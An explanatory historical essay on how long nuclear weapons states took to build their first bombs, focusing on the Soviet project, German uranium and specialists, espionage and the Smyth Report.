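# How long each nuclear weapons state took to build its first bomb, and what shortened the time

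## What a first bomb requires and how catch-up time is counted

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Seven other states have tested nuclear weapons since then, and Israel and South Africa built them without acknowledging a test. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counted thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver.

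Those ten states built their first bombs at very different times. The Soviet Union tested four years after the United States, China nineteen years after, and Pakistan more than half a century after. Some states started late, some had a great deal of help, and a few could probably have tested years before they did, so these gaps don't rank the countries by competence or by the quality of their spying. Comparing them fairly requires knowing what building a bomb involves and deciding when to start and stop counting.

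### From ore to test

Every bomb project begins with uranium, which occurs in ore all over the world, though mostly in traces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains that neutrons strike the nucleus of an atom and split it, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those split further atoms. Only a few isotopes (versions of an element that differ in weight) split easily. Uranium-235 is one of them, but it makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not split easily. A fission bomb therefore needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which can be mined.

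Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The work is laborious because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically the same element, so a plant has to sort them by a slight difference in weight. Engineers used electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion in the 1940s, and later projects used gas centrifuges. Plutonium is made in a reactor, where part of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. For either material, a government has to build and run an industry that is usually new to it.

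*Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) examines why ten states chose uranium, plutonium or both for their weapons programs. The United States pursued both at once because nobody had any experience to go by. The Soviet Union began with reactors to make plutonium and put resources into uranium enrichment after the war. India and Israel chose plutonium, and South Africa chose enriched uranium. Uranium resources affected the choice in only one of the ten cases. Relations with other governments and with smuggling networks mattered far more, so what a state could get from abroad often decided how it made its fissile material, the hardest part of building a bomb.

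A state also has to design the weapon, but the basics of bomb design are no longer secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a Washington think tank, judged that most contemporary states could draw a blueprint for an early type of atomic bomb, and noted that American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. It named fissile material as the major technical barrier. Turning a blueprint into a weapon that an army would accept still takes a technical team, special facilities and money. Once a state has the design and the material, it must assemble the bomb, and it usually tests it to find out whether it works.

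American spending is consistent with this. Grape and colleagues report estimates that enrichment accounted for about half the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, and that fissile material as a whole accounted for about 80 percent. An expensive task can finish early, so these shares are only suggestive evidence of how long each part took.

Analysts who leave out fissile material can misjudge how close countries are to a bomb. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, cited estimates that forty or more countries knew how to produce nuclear weapons. He added that they would also need the enriched uranium or plutonium. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traced how others repeated the number without this condition, until Greenpeace claimed that 35 to 40 countries could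 build bombs within several months. The political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke made a similar mistake when they rated countries on such things as chemical engineering, nitric acid production and car manufacture, without requiring fissile material. Their data for 2001 put Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a bomb five years later.

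The opposite mistake is to assume that a state with the material already has a bomb. American intelligence concluded in late 1993 that North Korea probably had one or two weapons, based on the plutonium that analysts believed it had. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, recounts how the word "probably" disappeared from this assessment over the following decade, and how North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was by far the weakest first test in history. Documents that the North Koreans handed over in 2008 suggested that they had taken no plutonium out of their reactor before 1992, so the analysts may well have been wrong about the material too. Designing the bomb, assembling it and organising the work take time and can go wrong, though they seldom seem to take as long as getting the material.

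### Where the clock starts and stops

The simplest measure of a follower's speed is its catch-up lag, the time between the American test of 16 July 1945 and the follower's own first test or first usable weapon. The dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and the lags are calculated from them.

| State | First test | Catch-up lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 |
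| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 28.8 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 52.9 |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 61.2 |

A test is a good point at which to stop the count because it is public and hard to dispute. Hymans adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which all but five states were to renounce the bomb, uses the same marker. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a device before 1967. However, a state can have a usable weapon before testing it. When the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, nobody had ever exploded a bomb of that type, although the Americans had tested a different type in New Mexico three weeks earlier. Nor does a test mean that a state has an arsenal. After its 1998 tests, India needed at least another year of work before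 it could claim a force ready for an emergency.

Israel and South Africa are missing from the table because neither has an acknowledged test, and their end dates are estimates. Hymans thinks Israel has had operational weapons probably since 1973 and perhaps since 1967, which gives a lag of about 22 to 28 years. According to Sagan, South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s, so its lag is about 35 to 44 years.

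The Vela incident, a 1979 event in the South Atlantic, is disputed. The Arms Control Association leaves it out of the tally because no government or international body has officially found that it was a nuclear explosion, but cites strong evidence from independent experts that Israel probably carried out a test there with South African cooperation. Grape and colleagues treat the South African help as established. The dispute hardly matters for Israel's lag, because on Hymans's dates Israel had been armed for years by 1979.

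A bigger problem with the lag is that it combines the time a state spent not trying to build a bomb with the time it spent trying. Pakistan decided to build a bomb only in 1972, according to the Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology*, so half of its 52.9-year lag had passed before the project began. Project duration instead measures the time from a state's decision to build a bomb to its first test or first usable weapon. Measured to its 1998 test, Pakistan's project took about 26 years, which is probably an overestimate, since some scholars credited Pakistan with an untested arsenal well before then.

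The end date can depend on politics as much as on engineering. India announced in 1966 that it could produce nuclear weapons within eighteen months, and tested eight years later. The announcement may have been a boast, but if it was accurate, most of those eight years were due to hesitation by Indian governments and are not evidence of how quickly Indian physicists could build a bomb.

Project duration has its own weakness. It can vary a good deal with the start date chosen, and governments do not always decide to build a bomb on a single day. The Soviet test took place in August 1949. The project took about four years if counted from August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to commit the state's full resources to it, but six and a half years if counted from February 1943, when the government founded Laboratory No. 2, its first institution for nuclear weapons research.

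The American project took about three years, counting from the 1942 launch date given in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation*. The Soviet project took only a little longer if counted from 1945, but about twice as long if counted from 1943. Writers who believe that espionage saved the Soviet Union a great deal of time will prefer the 1945 date, and sceptics will prefer 1943. Both dates are defensible because the laboratory was already working on reactors during the war, but on a much smaller scale than afterwards. The main advantage of the catch-up lag is that it is 4.1 years with either start date.

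Bleek deals with this problem by giving his reasons for each date, listing plausible alternatives and noting where other scholars disagree. Any average of project durations across many countries has the same uncertainty, so a difference of a year or two between such averages means little.

### Only the longest chain of tasks sets the date

Suppose, with invented numbers, that producing the fissile material for a state's first bomb takes 48 months. A separate team starts on the design at the same time and finishes in 30 months, 18 months before the material is ready. Assembly begins once both are ready and takes another 3 months, so the whole project takes 51 months.

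If a spy delivers a correct stolen design that saves the designers 18 months, they finish in 12 months instead of 30. They then wait 36 months instead of 18, and the bomb is still ready in month 51.

If a friendly government instead helps with the plants and cuts the time needed to produce the material by 12 months, the material is ready in month 36 and the bomb in month 39. Each month this help saves on the material also makes the bomb ready a month earlier.

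Planners call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. Here it runs through the material and the assembly. If M is the time for material, D the time for design and A the time for assembly, the total is

T = max(M, D) + A

and a change in D makes no difference as long as D stays below M. The method comes from the scheduling of industrial projects, but it suits this subject well. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, built it into a model in which one side tries to finish a first batch of weapons as fast as possible and the other tries to delay it.

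The critical path can shift, and then time savings no longer simply add up. If the friendly government had taken 24 months off the work on the material, the material would be ready in month 24 but the design only in month 30. The project would take 33 months, rather than the 27 given by simple subtraction. The stolen design would then save six months, because the project would finish in month 27 with it. The value of a secret therefore depends on how far along the rest of the project is. The same document could be useless to a state that was still struggling to build its plants but quite valuable to one whose ally had built them for it.

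In real projects, tasks share people and money, so a stolen design might free good physicists to work on reactors and so shorten the time needed to make the fissile material. Spies can also bring home information about reactors and enrichment plants, such as which methods worked and which failed, and that bears directly on making the material, the slow part of the job. Judging how much spying helped requires knowing which task the information shortened, by how much, and whether anyone was waiting for that task to finish.

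The same goes for the other explanations that historians and political scientists have given for fast and slow projects. One is published information, above all the Smyth Report, the official account of the bomb project that the American government released in August 1945. Another is the movement of scientists between countries. Some were captives taken from defeated Germany, and others came home from foreign laboratories with skills that no document contains. A third is foreign aid, which some states received in forms ranging from training for students to a complete reactor. The last is domestic science and industry, which every follower needed to make much use of stolen papers or foreign machines.

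Unlike the other requirements, leaders' commitment can shorten the catch-up lag without making the project any faster, because a ruler who decides early starts the project sooner. A ruler who gives the project first claim on money, labour and electricity can speed up work on the plants. Sagan objects that technical estimates of how fast a state could build a bomb tend to ignore how urgently its leaders want the weapon and whether its bureaucracy can carry out the plan.

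Each of these causes counts only for the time it took off the critical path, and estimating that time requires estimating how long the task would have taken without it. Archives can sometimes show what a spy handed over and when. But how long Soviet physicists would have needed to work out the same thing themselves is a matter of judgement, and people who knew the project well have disagreed about it.

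## How the Soviet Union reached its first test in 1949

Soviet physicists began studying nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, almost as soon as German chemists discovered it at the end of 1938. Most of the people who later led the Soviet bomb project came from the Physico-Technical Institute that Abram Ioffe had founded in Leningrad. Igor Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific head, and Yulii Khariton, who ran its weapons laboratory, both worked there.

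In 1939 and 1940 Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich published papers on the conditions for a chain reaction, either controlled, as in a reactor, or explosive. According to the historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), they then used a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published in an open journal to calculate how much fissile material a bomb would need. They found that a small amount would be enough. Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch reached the same conclusion from the same paper, and their memorandum set off the British bomb project. The Soviet calculation had no immediate effect, because Germany invaded in June 1941 before Khariton and Zeldovich could publish it.

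Opinions differ on how good Soviet nuclear physics was by then. Chernyshev (2025), a celebratory history from the weapons laboratory at Sarov, quotes a participant who thought it was about level with the leading Western laboratories. It lists a Leningrad cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, among the achievements of 1939. The reviewer of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books (1995) thought that Soviet physics as a whole had done well but that nuclear physics was not very strong. He noted Holloway's finding that the cyclotron did not run normally until the end of 1940. News of Western discoveries also arrived late.

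Stalin's purges also damaged Soviet physics. The physics institute in Kharkov lost many of its staff to arrest or execution in 1937–38, as nuremberg.media (2021) recounts, and the theorist Lev Landau escaped only because the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa interceded for him. Even so, three members of the institute applied in 1940 for patents on a uranium explosive and on methods of enrichment. The Soviet Union entered the war with scientists who understood quite well what building a bomb would require, but they had modest equipment and hardly any uranium.

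### The war years

The invasion stopped nearly all of this research. In October 1941 Moscow received a stolen British report that a bomb was feasible within a few years, but Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap and did nothing with it. The German army was also approaching Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was of little use against it.

In April 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin. He had noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, and correctly concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter alone would have moved Stalin to act. Intelligence about British and German work was reaching the leadership at about the same time. On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, Stalin signed an order to find out whether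 a uranium bomb was possible.

Ioffe, who had drafted the order, thought himself too old to lead the work and recommended younger men. Stalin's government chose Kurchatov, who was unsure that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and put him in charge by decree in February 1943. The Academy of Sciences formally established his Laboratory No. 2 in April.

In the spring of 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory still had fewer than 100 staff, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). Its cyclotron had come from Leningrad in pieces. Soviet metallurgists had made their first kilogram of uranium metal only in the autumn of 1944. Kurchatov had been working on a reactor design since 1943, but he could not build one. A graphite reactor needed far more uranium than he could get, and the alternative needed heavy water, which he didn't have either. In 1943 the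 Soviet Union bought a few hundred kilograms of uranium compounds from the United States. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, allowed the sale because a refusal might have revealed how much uranium mattered to the Americans.

The project moved faster after Beria took it over from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at the end of 1944. But when Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for more staff in May 1945, they wanted only about 400 people for the laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed at most about a thousand people, roughly as many as Germany's failed project.

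Between 1943 and the summer of 1945, Kurchatov assembled a team, read the intelligence and prepared a reactor design. This work saved time later, but he produced almost none of the material the project needed. So if the project is counted from 1943, its first two and a half years contributed much less than their length suggests.

### The crash programme

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. It created a Special Committee of nine people under Beria, with Kurchatov and Kapitsa as the only scientists. A new First Chief Directorate managed the mines, factories and reactors. In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and not to worry about expense. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, also quotes Stalin as saying, "Ask for whatever you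 like."

The committee had no legal powers of its own, but this hardly slowed it down. According to Chernyshev, its scientists and officials would agree on a measure, the government would issue it as a decree signed by Stalin about a week later, and ministries and factories then had to carry it out. Kapitsa disliked working under Beria. He wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score, asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, and left the committee.

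The committee could obtain almost anything except experienced physicists. At the end of 1945, the country's main physics institutes employed about 340 physicists, about 140 of whom worked on nuclear questions. About 100 specialists worked on the chemistry of radioactive materials. New university faculties trained more, but the first large classes, 760 graduates in 1949 and 1,200 in 1950, finished too late to contribute much to the first bomb. The project therefore relied on scientists whom Ioffe and his colleagues had trained before the war.

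Official figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, show that more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet atomic project in some way. About 200,000 of them worked in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany. More than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 staffed the laboratories and plants. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in 1950 that the total might be as high as 460,000. Chernyshev gives only 63,208 for 1951, which is closer to Holloway's number for laboratories and plants alone, so it probably leaves out the miners and builders. These figures are all from after the first test, and the workforce that produced the first bomb may well have been smaller.

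Many of these workers were prisoners. They dug uranium in Central Asia and put up the building for the first production reactor in the Urals. Holloway found that the state freed very few of the prisoners in the mines, even after they had served their sentences. Chernyshev adds that hundreds of workers, half of them girls and young women, received very high doses of radiation while making the first plutonium. Headcounts and casualties are probably a better measure of the project's burden than a sum in roubles, because the state set its own prices and forced much of the labour.

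Fear is often cited as one reason for the project's speed. In a well-known but disputed story, Beria had a list of the scientists he would shoot or imprison if the first test failed, and he used the same list to hand out medals when it succeeded. The reviewer of Holloway's book treats the list as real, but Holloway said in 2018 that nobody had ever found it and that he didn't believe it had existed. The scientists did know what Beria could do to them. His threats may have kept them working long hours, but the project still missed its original target of a 1947 test. Stalin received the project's leaders in January of that year, and no harsh punishments followed when the date had to move.

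### Which step held up the date

The plan ran about two years late, mainly because turning ore into plutonium takes many steps, and each step needs the product of the one before.

The first difficulty was getting uranium ore. According to *Soviet uranium boosters* in Physics Today, Russia opened its first mine for radioactive minerals in 1908, but the owners wanted radium, and no uranium industry followed. Stalin's government ordered uranium mining in November 1942. By Chernyshev's figures, Soviet mines yielded 2 tons of uranium in concentrates in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. When Soviet leaders approved a crash programme in August 1945, they did not know where its uranium would come from. They sent out large numbers of prospectors, including mountain climbers.

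The next task was to turn the ore into very pure uranium metal. A former munitions works at Elektrostal, near Moscow, did this from late 1945 and had a much better purification process running by June 1946. Other factories had to learn to make purer graphite than Soviet industry had ever needed. Once Kurchatov had enough uranium and graphite, he finished the experimental reactor in Moscow, which started up on 25 December 1946.

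The experimental reactor confirmed that the design worked and gave chemists small samples of plutonium, but it could not make enough for a bomb. That required a production reactor and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium. The government had ordered both on 1 December 1945, more than a year before the experimental reactor ran, so two steps that would normally follow one another partly overlapped. This must have shortened the critical path considerably, but it was risky, because an unexpected problem with the experimental reactor in Moscow could have made the work in the Urals useless. About 45,000 people built the Urals complex with very little machinery.

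The production reactor started in June 1948 and soon ran into trouble. Holloway recalled in his interview that it had to close for a year, but the other dates leave room only for stoppages of some months. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's own history of the project, the reactor was working satisfactorily by the autumn of 1948. The separation plant received its first used fuel on 22 December 1948, and the metal works received its first plutonium in February 1949. The metal works finished the bomb's plutonium parts in August 1949, and the bomb exploded at the test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August.

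Khariton's designers were ready by then. His laboratory at Sarov, founded in April 1946, had only 36 research staff in 1947, but they were working towards a copy of the American plutonium bomb, of which they had a stolen description. The test site took two years to build, starting in 1947. The test followed within weeks of the last plutonium parts, so neither the design nor the site seems to have delayed it.

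The Soviet Union was also building plants to enrich uranium, but they did not contribute to the first bomb. A large plant started up in 1948 but at first delivered no usable product, and the country had no highly enriched uranium for weapons until 1950 or 1951. Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have been a simpler uranium bomb if the enrichment plants had worked sooner. Building both kinds of plant insured against the failure of either, when nobody could be sure which would be ready first.

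Comparing the Soviet and American projects shows when the Soviet Union fell behind. The Soviet dates and the American reactor dates come from Chernyshev, and the gaps are calculated from them.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4.0 |
| First production reactor | late 1944 | June 1948 | about 3½ |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4.1 |

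The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, and the Soviets took 32. The Soviet production reactor followed the experimental one somewhat sooner than in America, but the Soviets lost that time getting plutonium out of it. Their first test came 4.1 years after the American one, and nearly all of that lag already existed when they started their first reactor in December 1946. Explaining the lag therefore largely means explaining why the Soviet Union started its first reactor four years after the United States did.

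The two programs took equally long but faced different difficulties. The Americans had to find out whether a bomb could be built at all. The Soviets knew that it could and had a good idea of how, but they were working in a ruined country with a much smaller industrial base.

Kurchatov had begun designing a reactor in 1943, so the design can't account for most of the delay. He was short of uranium and graphite. The shortage of uranium held up the project until the end of 1946, and producing and separating plutonium held it up from then on.

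### Uranium from Germany

The Soviet Union first found large amounts of uranium in Germany. In March 1945 Beria proposed sending search teams into the countries the Red Army was about to occupy, and close to 40 scientists eventually went. Oleynikov, who worked at another Russian weapons laboratory, notes that their absence must have stopped nearly all work in Moscow for about two months, since the only atomic laboratory had so few people. The trips were probably still the best use of the scientists' time.

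The first team reached Vienna in April and obtained about 340 kilograms of uranium metal. It also learned which German companies had been processing uranium, including the Auer Company. At Oranienburg, north of Berlin, another team found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide in Auer's bombed factory.

Khariton and his colleague Isaak Kikoin, who had not heard about Oranienburg, went looking for uranium on their own. At a Berlin factory that had made gas masks during the war, a bookkeeper pointed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's papers showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of it, but not where the shipment had ended up. They had one of the company's managers arrested, and after a night in the custody of military counterintelligence he named a town, Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten of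 them in the Soviet zone. The two physicists visited nine without success. In the tenth they found a tannery whose warehouse seemed to contain only barrels of lead for treating hides. The chief engineer then mentioned other barrels that another company had left there, which held more than 100 tons of uranium oxide.

Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the teams had brought home 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds, about forty times the seven tons of oxide that his laboratory had in May 1945. Oleynikov calculates that the German uranium was enough to start both the experimental reactor and the production reactor. Most of the plutonium in the first Soviet bomb was probably made from uranium that a German company had stored. The teams could have collected much more, but Holloway says that American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area they were about to hand over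 to the Soviets.

Khariton remembered Kurchatov telling him that the uranium taken from Germany had saved a year. Holloway and Oleynikov repeat this figure, but Chernyshev cites the same remark as "several years". All three rely on Khariton's memory of the conversation, so they can't confirm each other, but a year is more plausible. In 1946 Soviet geologists found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and mining there grew quickly. Waiting for this ore would have delayed Kurchatov's reactor, but a delay of several years would mean that the mines had taken until about 1949 to supply even one experimental reactor.

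The versions also differ on whether the year was saved on the first reactor (Holloway) or on the whole project (Oleynikov). A year's delay to the reactor might have delayed the project by somewhat less than a year, because construction in the Urals was already under way and could have continued in the meantime. But the production reactor also needed uranium, and more of it, so the test would probably have been delayed by most of that year.

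The mines mattered more as the project grew. The Soviet Union controlled the Erzgebirge through its occupation of East Germany, and also had the old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. By Chernyshev's own figures, about 73 percent of the natural uranium it had mined or accumulated by 1949 came from abroad. He nevertheless claims that the country solved its problems in complete isolation and without any assistance. No foreign government chose to help, but conquest gave the Soviet Union access to uranium, the one material its own territory wasn't yet supplying in quantity.

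### The German specialists

The search teams also brought back German scientists. One of them, Max Steenbeck, dismissed as nonsense the idea that these captives had more or less built the bomb for the Soviets, which many Americans believed in the 1950s. Britain and the United States had reached most of the best people first. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how the two countries interned the ten leading German nuclear scientists near London, took others from areas due to pass to the Soviet Union, and bombed the Auer factory to keep it out of Soviet hands.

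The number of Germans who worked on the Soviet project and related research matters less than what they did and when. Holloway puts the number at about 200 and Chernyshev at 250. Oleynikov counts almost 300 at a single institute by the late 1940s, including prisoners of war, whom the smaller totals perhaps leave out.

Nikolaus Riehl worked on uranium metal, which the first reactor needed urgently. He had been chief scientist at the Auer company, and he spoke fluent Russian because he was born in St Petersburg. In May 1945, two Soviet physicists dressed as colonels found him in a village west of Berlin and invited him to a few days of talks in the city, but he did not return home for ten years.

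Riehl's group set up the uranium plant at Elektrostal with equipment from Auer's factories. One important furnace went to Siberia by mistake, and a cargo plane had to bring it back. When Avraamy Zavenyagin, the secret police general who supervised the Germans, visited the workshop, he asked the Russian workers where each piece of equipment had come from, and every time they said Germany. For most of the first year, aircraft also brought in a key ingredient from a chemical works in Germany because no Soviet factory made it.

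Riehl's group first purified uranium with the methods it knew from Auer, then switched to a faster one that Riehl had read about in the Smyth Report. The faster method was in use by June 1946, six months before the experimental reactor started up. After the 1949 test, Riehl became the only German to receive the Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet honour.

Riehl's experience probably saved the Soviet Union some months on making uranium metal, the step that mattered most in 1946. He had made the metal on an industrial scale, and nobody else in the country had. It seems unlikely that he saved years, because Soviet engineers could do much of the work themselves and might have managed without him, though more slowly. They had already made small amounts of uranium metal, they soon supplied a better furnace than the German one, and according to some Russian accounts, a Moscow institute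 had started developing the next improvement in 1944. By 1950 the plant no longer needed the Germans.

The better-known German scientists worked on enrichment. Gustav Hertz had won a Nobel Prize in 1925, and Manfred von Ardenne was a successful inventor with his own laboratory in Berlin. Beria told von Ardenne to build the bomb. Von Ardenne feared that anyone who built it would never be allowed home, so he suggested working on isotope separation and leaving the bomb to the Russians. He, Hertz and Steenbeck went to two converted sanatoriums near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Serious work there began only at the end of 1945, partly because much of their equipment had gone to Kharkov. Hertz threatened to limit his work to physics at the level of 1900 unless he got better instruments.

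The German groups did useful work, but most of it came too late for the first bomb. Hertz and two colleagues spent over a month in late 1948 helping to find out why the first large enrichment plant wasn't producing anything. German teams designed parts for the next generation of enrichment machines, and Soviet factories began making these parts in 1949. Von Ardenne was still trying to perfect his own separation method in 1950, two years after a rival Soviet installation had started to enrich uranium. Steenbeck's group developed a centrifuge, with the Austrian Gernot Zippe in charge of the experiments, but Soviet industry didn't start using the technology until 1958.

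The German groups at Sukhumi worked on enriching uranium, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so their work could have brought the test forward only indirectly, by freeing Soviet scientists for other tasks. It probably freed few of them, because the Soviet physicists who collaborated with these groups, such as Kikoin and Lev Artsimovich, were running the enrichment effort themselves and stayed with it. The work of other German groups was even less relevant to the first bomb. One group worked on a new type of reactor that did not offer the advantage they had hoped for. Another designed a heavy water plant for a project that had already chosen graphite, and the plant opened in 1952 and never ran well.

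The Soviet government gave most of the Stalin Prizes of 1949 to people who had worked on weapon design and plutonium, including the uranium fuel. Many scientists from the enrichment programme did not receive theirs until 1951, after a bomb containing enriched uranium had exploded. This timing agrees with what is known about the plants, although governments award prizes for many reasons and some Germans at Sukhumi received theirs earlier. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviets did not need German help to build a bomb but got one sooner because of it. For the 1949 test, the help that saved time was mainly the uranium and Riehl's work.

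### How far Soviet science and commitment explain the four years

*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study from the US Air Force Academy, attributes the Soviet success to outstanding nuclear research before the war and to the top priority that the project received after Hiroshima. The project needed Ioffe's students to check the stolen documents and run the reactors, but without Stalin's decree they would have gone on working in a small laboratory.

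The decree's effect on the project's speed is hard to separate from that of the German uranium, which arrived in May and June 1945, shortly before the decree in August. The project had lacked both uranium and priority until that summer, so either Stalin's commitment or the uranium could explain the sudden acceleration that followed.

Chernyshev argues that an earlier decision would hardly have sped up the bomb, since the country had no uranium. This is probably too strong. Holloway observes that the Soviet Union found as much uranium as it needed once the search became a priority. A serious effort from 1943 could have started the prospecting two years sooner, solved the graphite problem before the uranium arrived, and brought more physicists back from other war work. But German uranium stocks and the Erzgebirge deposits were out of reach until 1945, and a country fighting for its survival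 could not have spared hundreds of thousands of people for mining and construction. An earlier start might have saved perhaps a year, but not the two and a half years between the founding of Laboratory No. 2 and the crash programme.

The best evidence for the strength of Soviet science is the country's first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953. Soviet physicists designed it on a principle of their own and largely without help from spies, so they would have built a fission bomb eventually. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have had a fission bomb by 1951 or 1952 even without American secrets.

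That estimate still assumes the uranium from Germany. Without it, the first test would have come later still, but the total delay would have been less than the sum of the two, because while waiting for ore, Soviet scientists could have worked out what the spies had not told them. With its own science and state commitment, the Soviet Union might have built a bomb in perhaps six to eight years, and it could easily have taken longer without the mines of Eastern Europe.

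## What the spies and the Smyth Report saved the Soviet Union

When the Soviet crash programme began in August 1945, its leaders knew, like everyone else, that an atomic bomb worked. Besides their own physicists' work, they could draw on the Smyth Report, the US government's account of how it had built the bomb, and a growing collection of stolen documents. The report and the documents overlapped a good deal, but they reached different people and could shorten different tasks.

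### What Hiroshima gave away

When the American project began, nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin said that this remained an open question inside the project until about 1943. Soviet scientists knew from the start of their crash programme that a bomb was possible, because Hiroshima had shown it.

Knowing that a bomb worked affected Soviet decisions, though it could not produce any uranium. By the summer of 1945 the Soviet leadership had been receiving secret reports on the British and American work for nearly four years. When Truman hinted at a new weapon during the Potsdam conference, Stalin had known about the American project for longer than Truman had. Yet he kept Kurchatov's laboratory small until after Hiroshima. Secret reports that a bomb might work had evidently moved him much less than public proof that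 one did, so that proof probably brought the crash programme forward. The end of the war in Europe must have helped too, since it freed people and factories.

Knowing that a plutonium bomb worked also made it less risky to order the plants in the Urals early. The order committed much of a ruined country's building capacity, and if nobody had ever made such a bomb, the Soviets would have done this without knowing whether one could work. Because the Americans had already made one, the only risk was that the Soviets would fail to build their own.

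In the late 1940s many American scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb was possible. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, explains that they were trying to prevent stricter secrecy. They reasoned that foreign scientists could study nature too, so nobody could keep a scientific fact from them permanently. Generals such as Groves thought that secrecy could make building a bomb slower and more expensive, though not prevent it, because a country starting from scratch would have to reinvent a great many industrial techniques.

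The later record supports the generals on this point. Every country that followed after 1945 knew that a bomb was possible, yet they took anywhere from four years to more than sixty to catch up. Knowing this may have spared all of them the fear of wasting their money, but it can't explain why the Soviet Union was faster than the rest.

### Why Groves let the Smyth Report out

The Smyth Report revealed much more. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired the physics department at Princeton, had worked on it since 1944 at Groves's request. Truman approved its release, and it came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki and before Japan surrendered.

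Groves was famously strict about security, but he wanted the Smyth Report published. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that Groves knew he would have to account for the vast sums he had spent. Groves also expected reporters, and the tens of thousands of people who had worked on the project, to start talking once the war was over. With a single official account, they would know that they could repeat anything in it but nothing beyond it. Some officials believed that the citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon. Groves also thought that foreign governments would soon piece together the general outline from newspapers anyway.

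Smyth and Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, drew up rules for what the report could include. According to Gordin, they allowed only information that a well-equipped laboratory could find out for itself within one to two years. Smyth could therefore explain the basic physics and describe which methods of producing fissile material had worked, and roughly how. He left out most of the engineering detail and did not mention implosion, the more complicated bomb design that the Americans had used for plutonium.

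Soviet translators quickly produced a Russian version of the report. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who reviewed it in 1948, found that it followed the original very closely. Unlike the stolen documents, the translation could go to anyone who needed it. Gordin describes it as a guide to methods of enrichment, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers the project drafted. Soviet planners could learn from the report and other open sources, such as testimony to Congress, how many plants they needed and the order of the processes. They could also learn from the report's gaps, because a subject that Smyth had conspicuously avoided was probably important.

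The physicist Frank von Hippel points out that the Smyth Report was accurate, although foreign readers had to fill in the details themselves. Soviet officials couldn't be sure of its accuracy in 1945. But a published book was less likely to be a trick than a stolen memorandum, because thousands of Americans would have recognised a false account. Kurchatov could also compare the report with what the spies had sent.

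### Whether Groves or his critics were right

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American project, thought the Smyth Report gave away too much. He complained that it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel" (quoted in Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a set of reviews of Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*). The British government was also uneasy about the report but deferred to the Americans.

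Groves and his critics disagreed about what would be useful to another country's bomb project. Groves guarded the most advanced technical details. His critics thought the general outline would save more time, because a country that knew which methods worked would discover the details as it went along. Gordin judges that, in the circumstances of the late 1940s, the critics were more right.

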